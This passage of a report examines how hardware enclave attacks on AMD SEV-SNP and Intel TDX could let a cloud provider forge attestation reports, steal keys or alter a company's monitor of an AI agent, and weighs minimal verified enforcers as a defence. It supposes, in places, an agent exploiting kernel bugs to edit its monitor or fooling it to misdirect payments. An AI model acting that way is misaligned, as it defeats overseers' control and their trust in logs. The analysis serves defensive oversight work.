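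### False reports from a genuine processor

Fabricked, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026, undermined the attestation reports themselves. AMD builds its server processors from several smaller chips joined by an internal network. The provider's start-up firmware sets up part of this network. AMD doesn't trust that firmware, so the Secure Processor is supposed to check the settings before it turns on SEV-SNP's protections.

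Schlüter, Wech and Shinde found in *FABRICKED* that the Secure Processor didn't check whether the firmware had locked the settings that route memory traffic. During start-up, the Secure Processor writes a table that controls which software may access each page of memory. The researchers could stop those writes from reaching memory. The Secure Processor then reported a successful start, although the table that should have kept the hypervisor out was incomplete.

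An attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the firmware, but not physical access. The researchers let a virtual machine pass attestation with debugging off, then switched debugging on, which let them read and change its memory. Over 1,006 trials, this took 1.6 milliseconds on average, and the virtual machine had no way to detect it. They also made an altered virtual machine produce attestation reports with an unaltered machine's launch digest, which worked every time.

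A forged report like this would pass nearly every check the company makes before it releases the payment credential. AMD's certificate would be genuine, the signature valid, the nonce fresh and the digest correct. The company's new ten-minute payment tokens wouldn't help, since the provider could forge a report for each renewal. The exception is the firmware version check, which could reveal the problem only after AMD had released a fixed version to compare with.

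AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) scores the flaw at 5.9. AMD released fixes for its main server processors between 26 November and 15 December 2025. The researchers had confirmed the flaw on Zen 5, a recent generation, but the fixes also cover Zen 3 and Zen 4.

Researchers have found several other ways to undermine the Secure Processor. *RMPocalypse* (2025) had already exploited a different flaw in how the Secure Processor sets up the same table, on every generation of AMD processors that supports SEV-SNP. *BreakFAST* (2026) describes how to make the Secure Processor perform privileged writes for an attacker.

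*Mior* (November 2026) again left the table incomplete and allowed forged reports. According to The Hacker News, it also needs a device such as a graphics card, which servers that run AI models usually have. In tests on a single model of processor, the step that opened a virtual machine's memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. Mior is a separate flaw, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't remove it.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* gives a reason to expect more such flaws. The settings of the processor's internal network span dozens of components that affect one another, and nobody can test every combination or prove at scale that they are all safe. The network therefore doesn't meet Anderson's requirement that a security mechanism be small enough to check completely.

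The table groups the main cases by their most serious effect on oversight.

| Effect | Case | Access needed | What researchers obtained | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Leak:** may reveal what the monitor looks for | TDXRay (May 2026), Intel TDX | Host software | Prompts to a language model; an encryption key | Software can disguise its memory use; the researchers want changes to TDX |
| | Skyfall (November 2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor | Processor register contents; a disk-encryption key | Microcode dated August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for November |
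| **Loss of integrity:** may alter the monitor's verdict | Plundervolt (2019), Intel SGX | Administrator rights on the host | Wrong calculations, and keys recovered from them | An update that can switch off the voltage control |
| | StackWarp (January 2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor, with multithreading on | A private key, a login without the password, administrator rights | Microcode from July 2025 |
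| **False report:** may hide a leak or an altered monitor | Foreshadow (2018), Intel SGX | Software on the host | Enclave contents, including attestation keys | Microcode, new keys, and a hardware fix in later processors |
| | Fabricked (April 2026), AMD SEV-SNP | Hypervisor and start-up firmware | Access to all of a virtual machine's memory; forged reports | Firmware from November 2025 |
| | Mior (November 2026), AMD SEV-SNP | The same, plus a device such as a graphics card | The same | SEV firmware dated August 2026; firmware for server makers planned for December |

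### The vendors' case

AMD had fixes for StackWarp and Fabricked months before either became public. Vendors also search for flaws and find many. AMD (2026) says audits by its own staff and outside parties found its February batch of flaws, one of which had a severity score of 8.7, well above StackWarp or Fabricked. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* that Intel and AMD published more than 50 advisories in November, covering over 200 vulnerabilities. Some were critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and some still had no fix. The number of flaws is worrying, but it also shows that people are examining these products closely.

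Researchers haven't scrutinized every vendor's product equally, however, so the number of published breaks doesn't show which is safer. Schlüter and colleagues considered studying Intel's processors too, but chose AMD's because AMD publishes documentation and source code, while Intel keeps its equivalent checks secret. They cite a review of Intel's TDX by Google's Project Zero, which considered malicious firmware and found no weakness, though the reviewers complained about missing specifications and source code.

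The access these attacks need is hard to get in some settings. Fabricked requires modified firmware, which a lone employee at a large cloud provider would probably struggle to install unnoticed. But an anonymous operator on an open network can install any firmware the hardware accepts.

Vendors also deliberately leave some side channels for application developers to handle. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* excludes leaks through the controls for sharing cache and memory bandwidth from SEV-SNP's threat model, the published list of attacks SEV-SNP is meant to resist. AMD's *SNPeek* covers a research toolkit of that name and describes the leaks it measured as already known. AMD responded to a timing leak in its Zen processors by pointing to its existing advice for software developers.

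AMD took a similar view of PowerHooK, which recovers parts of encryption keys from readings of the processor's power use. AMD called it another way to exploit known vulnerabilities and noted that it depends on access to those readings. Customers can set a launch policy that requires the host to switch the readings off.

The practical argument for this division of work is that giving every virtual machine its own caches and memory channels would be expensive, and that developers know best which of their data are secret. That is reasonable for someone writing a cryptographic library, but less so for the company, because, as Wilke notes, much of the appeal of a confidential virtual machine is that customers can move existing software into it with few changes. *TDXRay* adds that developers lack practical, general tools even for measuring such leaks, although it and SNPeek are steps towards them.

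Vendors sometimes build in defences themselves. After the attacks on SGX, Intel added one to TDX to stop a host from pausing a virtual machine after each instruction. Wilke found a flaw that let an attacker avoid triggering this defence.

### What a patch leaves unresolved

The provider has to install most of these updates, although the company may want protection from that provider. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* advises customers to ask their provider whether it has deployed the fix. The company can check this itself instead, because its verifier already rejects firmware with known flaws and AMD publishes the version numbers that include the fix.

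In the published demonstration, the researchers forged the launch digest but not the firmware version, which is tied to the chip's signing key. The version check should therefore still reject an unpatched server. But the check relies on the Secure Processor being sound, and in May AMD (2026) disclosed a flaw that might have let a host administrator run code on that processor.

Updates can also take a long time to arrive. AMD sends firmware to server makers, who adapt it and pass it on, while operating systems can distribute microcode separately. More than a year after AMD released its microcode for StackWarp, Debian Linux's *CVE-2025-29943* still listed the packages for two releases as vulnerable. A server running those releases may have received the fix through its firmware, but an overseer shouldn't assume it did.

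Keeping a flaw secret before publication favours cloud providers, who have to learn of it before their customers in order to install the fix. Schlüter and colleagues acknowledge that this is a difficulty, because a provider may be the attacker. The researchers told AMD about Fabricked on 3 August 2025. The first fix came 115 days later, and AMD published its advisory 139 days after that. The researchers informed only AMD, which took charge of coordinating with everyone else.

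The company can shorten its own exposure by requiring new firmware soon after each release, without waiting to learn what the update fixes. If the deadline is too short, the company will lose access to honest servers whose makers are slow to supply updates. This rule also wouldn't have protected it during the first 115 days, when no fix existed.

A patch also can't restore confidence in old logs. If the company's server ran vulnerable firmware last year, the attestation reports from that period don't rule out a forged digest or an altered monitor. The company can check the payments in those logs against the payment service's statements, but it may have no second record of the files the agent read or the commands it ran.

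## What can someone with physical access to the server do?

AMD could fix StackWarp and Fabricked with updates, but no update can change how current server processors encrypt their memory. Between September 2025 and September 2026, researchers published four attacks that exploit this encryption method. In each one, the attacker opens the server and fits an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot. The attacker also needs control of the server's software. The company's hosting provider has both kinds of access.

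### Encrypted memory that can be out of date

The first version of SGX, on desktop and laptop processors, hid an enclave's memory from outsiders and could also detect whether someone had changed the memory (integrity) or put back an old value (freshness). Server versions gave up both guarantees, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), a poster about one of the four attacks. In exchange, the amount of memory that SGX could protect rose from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. To check freshness, a processor needs a protected record of how often it has written to each part of memory, and it has to consult that record on every read. For a terabyte, the record would be very large and the extra reads would slow the processor down.

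Server processors also use a simpler kind of encryption. *TEE Anchor* (2026), a paper on defending enclaves against physical attacks, describes how the processor mixes the memory address into the encryption, so the same data produces different ciphertext at different addresses. At any one address, however, the encryption is deterministic, meaning that the same data always produces the same ciphertext until the key changes.

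A toy cipher shows what goes wrong. Suppose the processor encrypts a number by adding a secret number to it, and the company's monitor writes each verdict to the same address, as 1 for "approve" or 2 for "refuse". The table compares a secret number that stays at 37 with one that changes at every write.

| Payment | Verdict | Secret number always 37 | New secret number each time |
|---|---|---|---|
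| First | Approve (1) | 38 | 37 + 1 = 38 |
| Second | Approve (1) | 38 | 84 + 1 = 85 |
| Third | Refuse (2) | 39 | 11 + 2 = 13 |
| Fourth | Approve (1) | 38 | 59 + 1 = 60 |

Someone who sees only the third column doesn't know the secret number but can tell that the third payment got a different verdict. If they also know that the first payment went out, they know that 38 means "approve" and can start a dictionary of ciphertexts and their meanings. A real cipher scrambles blocks of 128 bits, so similar data wouldn't give similar ciphertexts, but repeats would still be visible. The last column reveals nothing. According to *TEE Anchor*, the early SGX processors varied their encryption at every write, much as in the last column.

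The second problem is that the processor can read an old value as if it were current. Suppose the monitor keeps the day's approved spending, in thousands of dollars, at an address where the secret number is always 62. The total is 10, so the memory holds 72. The monitor then approves a payment of $15,000, and the processor encrypts the new total, 25, as 87. If that write never reaches the memory chip, the chip still holds 72. The processor later reads 72, subtracts 62 and gets 10, the total before the last payment. With a daily cap of $30,000, the agent could then spend another $20,000 and end the day at $45,000.

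*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares this kind of memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If the processor had used a different secret number for the second write, say 18, it would have subtracted 18 from the old 72 and got 54. This result is also wrong, but early SGX stored check values with the data, so the processor would have found the mismatch.

### From $170,000 to $159

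*An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker could learn an enclave's secrets by watching the traffic between processor and memory. The attack used memory addresses, which the processor doesn't encrypt, so better encryption of the data would not have stopped it. Chuang and colleagues cite that paper for an estimate that such equipment costs about $170,000, and add that organisations using enclaves often dismissed physical attacks as expensive laboratory exercises.

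The later attacks cost far less. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of server memory.

| Attack | Memory | Cost of parts | Products affected | Most serious result for an overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under €50 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Corrupted or outdated data in protected memory |
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX | A stolen attestation key |
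| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A stolen Intel provisioning key |
| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | $159 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | A false launch measurement on TDX |

Battering RAM lets an attacker change what an enclave reads from memory. KU Leuven (2025), where part of the team works, warns that the attack leaves no trace. The company therefore couldn't detect it by inspecting the software later. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the attack affects all systems with DDR4 memory that depend on these protections in public clouds.

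WireTap only observes memory traffic. In another article by The Hacker News (2025), its researchers described the two attacks as complementary, with WireTap mainly breaking confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaking integrity. The difference matters less to an overseer because the WireTap team extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports. With that key, an attacker can run software outside an enclave and present it as running inside one. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* put the cost of the second-hand parts at under $1,000.

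Both attacks applied to an older generation of Intel server processors. About four weeks later, TEE.fail showed that the DDR5 memory in newer machines does not prevent such attacks. Chuang and colleagues built a DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts, using tools that a hobbyist would own.

They used it to extract an Intel provisioning key from a machine with the status "UpToDate", Intel's rating for a platform that has its required security updates. This key belongs to the small Intel program that certifies the Quoting Enclave's signing key. With it, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and produce valid reports for software that was not running in an enclave.

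A report like this would pass the check that helped against Fabricked. The company's verifier rejects old firmware, but the firmware here is current, and the report correctly shows that.

Chuang and colleagues also passed NVIDIA's attestation, apparently without having to break the GPU's own protections, by presenting an attestation from a different computer as their own. This worked because only measured software in the virtual machine links the GPU's report to the processor's, and a provider that can forge the processor's report doesn't have to run that software. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, passed the checks this way while their workloads ran outside any enclave.

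An attacker can also take the data an enclave protects without stealing the attestation keys. Secret, a blockchain network that keeps its users' data confidential, shares one master key among its participants' enclaves. The researchers extracted one participant's private key from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key. Stronger protection for Intel's attestation programs would not have prevented this.

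On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine. OpenSSL's signing code runs the same way whatever the key is, which protects it from many software side channels but doesn't prevent equal pieces of data from producing equal ciphertexts. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide ciphertext on the wires to the memory. The extracted keys belonged to an application, and AMD's Secure Processor signs attestation reports with a different key. But the company's monitor signs the evening log with a key in the same kind of virtual machine, so a provider that extracted that key could forge the log.

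DDRop exploits the missing freshness guarantee with a device that makes chosen writes disappear, as in the spending total example. De Meulemeester and colleagues list the parts for one set at $159, based on prices for a batch of ten and excluding development and assembly labour. They have published the designs, so others don't have to pay for development. According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of a fully updated TDX system. Earlier attacks had only read data from it.

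On TDX, the researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement with a legitimate machine's. Intel's software then produced a valid report containing the false measurement. If the company rented a TDX server, the provider could do the same with an altered copy of the monitor, and the key server would send that copy the payment credential.

TDX protects memory in one of two modes. The default, logical integrity, has no cryptographic check on the data, while the optional cryptographic integrity mode adds one. The false launch measurement worked in both modes because the attacker's virtual machine was changing data encrypted under its own key. The researchers could also read another customer's virtual machine, but only in the default mode. They switched on its debug mode (each attempt had a 50% chance of working), copied out its memory, and then put the original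 data back. The victim's attestation status never changed.

An overseer using Intel servers has good reason to ask for the stricter mode, but that mode would mostly help with privacy. A provider could still substitute a different monitor and pass attestation.

De Meulemeester and colleagues report that DDRop can also interfere with protected virtual machines on AMD servers, but they describe forged attestation only for TDX. This is only limited reassurance for the company, which rents an AMD server, because Fabricked and Mior forged AMD attestation reports without any physical access.

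### Three minutes or forty-five

Published figures for how long these attacks take differ widely, partly because they measure different things. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, quotes a press report that calls TEE.fail a "three-minute attack". De Meulemeester and colleagues write that someone can install DDRop "in minutes" during a single visit and do the rest through software. Briefly's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, an online summary of the SecurityWeek article, says WireTap takes about 45 minutes to extract the key once the device is in place.

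A guard or a camera can catch someone only while they are at the machine, so how long they stay there matters more than how long the extraction takes. Three minutes seems too short for the whole TEE.fail attack. De Meulemeester and colleagues describe earlier DDR5 interposers as bulky and say that these devices required slowing the memory down, which makes them easier to notice. Their own board is compact and runs at full speed, so an attacker could probably leave it in place for months.

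The company might notice the shutdown for the installation, since technicians normally remove memory modules only when a server is off. But servers also shut down for ordinary maintenance, and the provider could install the board before the company's virtual machine ran there. DDRop also warns that someone could plant an interposer while a server is in transit or being set up.

### Whose job is physical security?

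Intel and AMD don't dispute that the attacks work. On 28 October 2025, the day TEE.fail became public, Intel repeated in its *TEE.fail* (2025) that it considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD wrote in its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope. It had given the Battering RAM team the same answer in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*.

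AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and might let someone run their own code on the Secure Processor. AMD considered this attack out of scope too, but released firmware in December 2025 as an extra layer of defence. It may have done so mostly because firmware could address that flaw. By contrast, Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with microcode, according to Chuang and colleagues, and *TEE Anchor* also concludes that a proper fix needs new hardware.

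Software can help a little in the meantime. A reader's comment on Schneier's post quotes a proposal from TEE.fail to store a changing counter next to each piece of data before the processor encrypts it, so that ciphertexts stop repeating. This would double the space the data takes up, and it wouldn't restore freshness, because an old block would still contain its old counter.

As Asad and colleagues explain, the same firm usually owns the building and runs the hypervisor, so the vendors' position requires customers to trust their provider in one role but not the other. Under SEV-SNP's threat model, customers trust that firm not to attack the running hardware but don't trust it as the operator of the hypervisor. This distinction makes some sense because an intruder on another continent can take over a hypervisor, and one stolen password may open thousands of servers, while someone with an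 interposer has to visit each machine. Rob Stubbs, another commenter on Schneier's post, argues that a processor can hardly protect a whole system from every physical threat, and that doing so takes the kind of anti-tamper mechanisms found in dedicated devices for storing keys.

The threat model includes untrusted technicians who can reach hardware that isn't running, according to Asad and colleagues, and it assumes that interposer attacks require possession of the running machine. DDRop makes these two kinds of access harder to separate, because a technician could fit the interposer board while the server is off and a colleague who controls the hypervisor could use it remotely weeks later.

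The researchers mainly object that many people use enclaves because they don't want to trust whoever holds the machine. Chuang and colleagues found that many of the applications they examined used enclaves for this reason, although vendors design server enclaves for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. Schneier agrees that the attacks need physical access, but says this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against".

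Schneier is right about why people buy enclaves, but the vendors' technical documents do exclude these attacks. The exclusion gives customers no way to find out whom they are trusting. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach et al., 2025) pointed this out in June 2025, before any of the four attacks became public. Users have to rely on the host to keep attackers away from the hardware, but a standard attestation doesn't identify the host, so a report from a server in somebody's garage can look as good as one from a guarded data centre.

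### The four settings again

Physical security makes the most difference at a large cloud provider. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres are better protected, since an attacker has to install the interposer directly. DDRop also requires control of the server's software. At a well-run provider, the people who can open a rack often can't log in to the hypervisor, so a dishonest technician would need an accomplice. Attacks that steal an attestation key are more worrying, because one visit can yield a key that signs false reports for other machines.

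However, guards work for the provider, so they can't protect the company from a decision by the provider's management or an order from its government. De Meulemeester and colleagues include legal compulsion among the ways an attacker might gain access to a server, and KU Leuven mentions large-scale government surveillance. A company that pays ordinary invoices can reasonably accept this risk, provided it knows its server is in the provider's building. Some projects now try to prove a machine's location.

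When a customer owns the hardware, the firm supplying the agent has no guards of its own on site, so a customer who wants to loosen the monitor's limits can take as long as it likes. The parts needed to tamper with the server cost less than many software licences, and a contract clause forbidding tampering is hard to enforce if the tampering leaves no trace. Most customers won't go to this trouble, and the supplier may be able to rely on the business relationship. The enclave still protects the monitor from an intruder who has broken into the customer's network, but it offers little protection from a customer determined to alter the monitor.

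BuilderNet is one of several open networks that have already served as test cases. It uses TDX to assemble blocks of transactions for Ethereum and handles millions of dollars each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract configuration secrets and trade ahead of other people's transactions without detection. An anonymous operator who can earn money this way has a clear reason to spend $1,000 on equipment. If the company ran its agent on such a network, it should assume that the operator could read the payment credential and alter the log.

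The falling price of these attacks matters little in a rival state's data centre, because a state could have afforded $170,000 in 2020. It could also use methods that no hobbyist has, such as probing a chip under a microscope, which Rezabek and colleagues list among the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. The guards at such a site take orders from the party under inspection and would help conceal the attack. TEE.fail and DDRop still matter to inspectors because they show that fully updated processors can produce valid reports about software that isn't running as described. Unless inspectors control who opens the servers, a signed report from that site is little more reliable than the operator's own claim.

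## How small can the trusted computing base be made?

The company can't redesign the processor in its rented server, but it chooses most of the software inside its confidential virtual machine and could include much less of it. *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an article by an operating-systems researcher at UNSW Sydney, gives a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. By that rule, the roughly 3.2 million lines of Linux in a typical confidential virtual machine contain between 3,000 and 10,000 bugs. Many will be harmless, but a single bug could let an agent running on that kernel edit the monitor.

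An overseer can also try to depend on fewer suppliers, or on fewer secrets, such as signing keys. Reducing one of these often increases another.

### Code, suppliers and secrets

Moving the monitor into an SGX enclave on the rented server takes the whole operating system out of the trusted computing base. However, the company must then trust Intel as a supplier and rely on Intel's keys staying secret. TEE.fail extracted one of those keys from a fully updated machine. If the monitor ran on a computer in the company's office, the company would need no attestation key, because it could see which machine it was using.

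Writing a kernel in a memory-safe language similarly reduces how much of its code must be trusted, but the compiler that checks the rest must then be trusted too. *Asterinas* (2025) describes a Linux-compatible kernel written in Rust, whose compiler rejects most memory errors. Only 14.0% of the kernel's code counts as trusted, compared with 43.8% for Tock, a Rust kernel for small devices. The 14.0% figure also depends on which property the overseer needs. The compiler can't check whether a file system loses the last line of a log, so an overseer who needs a complete log has to trust more of the kernel.

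*CCX* (2026) describes a way to run unmodified SGX programs on Arm processors, which would make the programs' owners less dependent on Intel. The method adds 4,462 lines to Arm's firmware. That is less than 1% of the firmware's 593,000 lines, but all the added code runs at the highest privilege level, where a bug can defeat every other protection.

Gloria Z suggests using several parties' keys in attestation so that no single vendor can forge a report. The company would have more keys and certificates to track, and an outage at one vendor could block a genuine report.

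### From five million lines to ten thousand

In *Confidential Serverless Computing*, Sabanic, Misono and colleagues (2025) counted the code behind several ways of running short programs in the cloud. Their design, Hacher, comes from the same university as Omega and, like Omega, divides a confidential virtual machine into privilege levels. Linux runs inside the machine at a less privileged level, where it carries encrypted requests and can't read the protected programs' memory. The table lists their figures alongside Heiser's for seL4, a very small kernel.

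| Arrangement | Lines of code | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential virtual machine with ordinary Linux | 4,824,000 | Firmware, kernel and supporting software |
| Hacher | 1,112,000 | Firmware and supporting software, with Linux outside the trusted part |
| Gramine, which can run a single program in an SGX enclave | 36,000 | Gramine's own code, without the program |
| seL4 | 10,000–12,000 | The kernel alone, with no drivers, file system or network |

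Sabanic and colleagues count 2,054,000 lines for Gramine because they include the host's kernel and firmware. SGX's design excludes both from the trusted computing base, so the smaller figure is fairer for an enclave.

Hacher is 4.3 times smaller than the ordinary confidential virtual machine, and it also starts faster. Starting a program from nothing took 2.4 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds to start a confidential virtual machine. But 70% of the remaining code is supporting software for the programs, so a company that writes its monitor in Python would have to trust Python in either design.

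These counts are rough. *More Granular, Less Trust* (2026) puts Linux at 26 million lines, about eight times the kernel figure that Sabanic and colleagues use, probably because a given machine compiles only a fraction of the source. *safeL4* (2026), which describes a complete Rust operating system of 22,018 lines, warns that code size does not fully represent the trusted base because it leaves out assumptions about everything underneath the code.

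The company could get some of the benefit without a new kernel. Gloria Z describes a minimal image that contains only the kernel, a startup program and the application, with no shell, remote login or package manager. She adds that the ideal image would omit the kernel too, but running a model requires a GPU driver, which needs a kernel.

That requirement applies to the model and the agent, not the monitor. If the company moved the monitor into a second confidential virtual machine, the monitor's image could leave out the shell, the GPU driver and everything else the agent uses. Only the monitor's machine would receive the payment credential, so the agent's larger and messier machine could fail without letting a forbidden payment through.

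### What seL4's proof covers

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that only the most basic functions, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs, run with the processor's full privileges. Drivers and file systems run as ordinary programs. The kernel is small enough that its developers could do what Anderson's panel wanted in 1972 and check it completely.

They did this with a computer-checked mathematical proof. Its central part shows that the kernel's C code always does what its specification requires, which rules out crashes and the memory errors that intruders usually exploit. Further proofs show that a kernel with this specification can stop programs from reading or altering one another's data without permission. On some processor types, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled kernel matches the C code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. In 2026 the seL4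 Foundation announced that the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors was complete.

Heiser describes an arrangement in which untrusted programs, including a whole Linux virtual machine, can each communicate only with one trusted component. This would suit an overseer, who could run the agent in the Linux machine and use the company's monitor as the trusted component. Even if the agent took over its copy of Linux completely, the kernel beneath it would prevent it from directly reaching the network or the monitor's memory.

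The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists most of the assumptions the proof depends on. Heiser adds that the proof covers only one processor core. Several of these assumptions are awkward to rely on when the server is rented.

| What the proof assumes | What this means for the company |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code (on Arm) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | People have to review these lines by hand |
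| The hardware works as specified and nobody has tampered with it | The provider has the hardware |
| Devices that access memory directly are absent or well behaved | A GPU is such a device |
| For confidentiality, the model of the hardware includes every channel that could leak | It leaves out timing, which the host can measure |

Processors have a component that restricts which memory a device can reach, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, no verified version of the kernel accounts for it. This is another reason to keep the GPU away from the monitor.

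The hardware assumption is even harder to justify in a confidential virtual machine. The provider's hypervisor supplies the interrupts and describes the devices, so part of what a guest kernel treats as hardware is software that an adversary may control. The Heckler attack exploited this with malicious interrupts. seL4's proof wouldn't apply to a machine that behaved this way, though the proof itself would still be valid.

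seL4 is also hard to use, because everything above the kernel has to come from somewhere else. LionsOS, an operating system built on it, supplies many of the missing parts and keeps them small. Its driver for one network device has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux, and a second-year student wrote it.

### When AI agents write the proofs

The first proof of seL4's C code took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of code. Heiser writes that the effort grows with the square of the specification's length, so small kernels have a large advantage. Suppose the specification grows in step with the code. The Linux kernel in the confidential virtual machine is about 374 times as long as the code in that proof, so it would take:

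374² × 11 ≈ 1.5 million person-years

If Linux could be divided cleanly into 374 modules the size of seL4, verifying it would take less effort, about 4,100 person-years at 11 per module. Heiser calls this kind of calculation highly optimistic, because the modules' specifications would together be longer than the original specification.

AI agents have now changed how much work verification takes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used them to verify xv6, MIT's 6,657-line teaching kernel, in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. The result goes further than seL4's in some respects, since it covers eight processor cores, the start-up code and the exact bytes of the compiled kernel. Unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, it does not cover leaks between processes.

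The agents wrote about 1.6 million lines of proof, which nobody has to read because a separate program checks every step. People had to design the overall approach, and their instructions to the agents were about three times the length of the paper. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor. The proof depends on that model being correct.

Other projects are larger or closer to the company's server:

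- Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, gives the length of the proofs in the title.
- Google DeepMind's agents verified the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal down to machine instructions, as Kohli and Chaudhuri report in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (2026).
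- Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a complete compiled program running on Linux. It uses the x86 instruction set, which AMD's server processors share.
- Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* applies AI provers to Binder, the part of Linux that passes messages between programs on Android.

AI also finds flaws in code that nobody has verified. *Combining Agentic AI and Lightweight Formal Methods To Find Bugs* (Katsura, Memarian and Sewell, 2026) describes an agent that wrote specifications for pKVM, the hypervisor that isolates virtual machines on Android. The agent found four serious, previously unknown bugs, including some that could leak a virtual machine's memory or corrupt the hypervisor's. Every bug it classified as serious was real. The experiment took less than a month of human work and a ChatGPT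 Pro subscription.

Attackers can buy the same subscription, so an overseer who relies on a large unverified kernel should expect other people, and perhaps the agent itself, to find the kernel's bugs sooner than they would have a few years ago. Verification is also becoming practical for larger programs. A small team can now verify a kernel of several thousand lines in a few months. At the rate xv6 was verified, the kernel in the confidential virtual machine would take about 130 years, though many agents can work in parallel and the 123 libraries suggest that this scales well.

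Even when proofs are easy to produce, someone still has to decide what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. For example, the company could have an agent prove that its monitor never approves a payment above the limit. If the specification applied the limit to each payment separately, the proof would still be correct for a monitor that let an agent split one over-limit payment into ten smaller ones.

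### A small enforcer and a capable monitor

Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* for letting AI write proofs. It doesn't matter if the model produces nonsense, because a small, verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. The powerful model can therefore do the difficult work without being trusted, as long as people can trust the simple checker that decides what to accept.

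A proof checker can be small only because "valid proof" has an exact definition. Some oversight tasks, such as recognising a suspicious invoice, have no such definition, so the monitor needs a large model. Nobody can verify that model the way seL4's developers verified their kernel, both because it has billions of parameters and because there is no specification to check them against.

The company can sometimes turn a question of judgement into one that a simple program can check. For example, it could require every invoice to match a purchase order signed by an employee and a delivery note signed by the warehouse. The agent or a model finds the right documents, and the enforcer only compares amounts and signatures. This works for payments because businesses spent centuries developing such paperwork. It works much less well for a shell command that starts a 300-line script the agent has just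 written. A simple checker can forbid or confine the script, but it can't determine its purpose.

Published designs with a small enforcer mostly confine the agent. Omega's rules, which stopped all the attacks in the harmful-tool-call tests described earlier, can be very short. In an example from Bodea and colleagues, two lines of policy allow an agent to call one market-data tool and send messages to one other agent. Those lines take seconds to read, but the software that enforces them is large.

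The xv6 proof comes closer to a small enforcer that people can fully check. It covers a sandbox in which a user can run any program, even a malicious one. The theorem implies that the program can't damage the kernel or modify files, except those already open when it started. The program can still print anything to the screen, and the proof doesn't rule out its learning other programs' secrets. An overseer who put an agent in such a sandbox would have strong evidence that it couldn't edit the log, but no evidence about the quality of its work.

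If the enforcer applies a daily cap of $30,000 and a list of approved suppliers, an agent that completely fools the capable monitor can misdirect at most $30,000 a day, and only to firms on the list. The daily cap has no obvious equivalent for an agent that writes software or handles confidential documents.

### From source code to measurement

Verifying the enforcer's source code is of little use to outsiders unless they can tell that the server is running the same code. The attestation report gives them only a hash. The company knows the right hash because it built its own monitor, but a customer who hosts someone else's monitor doesn't.

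A reproducible build lets outsiders check which source code a server's image was built from without taking the developer's word for it. The developer publishes the source code and fixes every input to the build, including the compiler and libraries, by its hash. Anyone can then build the image and should get exactly the same bytes. If the image's measurement matches the one in the attestation report, the server started an image built from that source code. Outsiders still have to trust the compiler, since a compiler with a backdoor would insert the same backdoor into every build.

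Gloria Z notes that full reproducibility is not yet the norm. Developers often use a trusted build service such as GitHub Actions, which signs a statement about what it built and from which source. This saves a lot of work but adds a supplier to the trusted computing base.

Checking a monitor against its source code also doesn't show whether everyone is getting the same version. A developer could publish a trustworthy monitor and give one customer a different one. A transparency log is a public list of released measurements that nobody can alter without detection. If clients refuse any version whose measurement isn't in the log, the developer can't give one customer a special version without publishing its hash there. WhatsApp's phone app makes this kind of check. The log doesn't prevent a developer from releasing a bad version, and it won't deter one much unless somebody examines new entries.

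An inspectorate and the state it monitors could each use these methods to build the monitor independently and confirm that it records what the agreement allows and nothing else. But publishing the monitor also helps anyone who wants to evade it, as with the guardrails that a dishonest developer can test in private. The overseer could publish the small enforcer, which doesn't need secrecy to work, and keep the capable monitor's instructions private. The other side would then have to accept some code it couldn't read, preferably running where that code had access to very little information.

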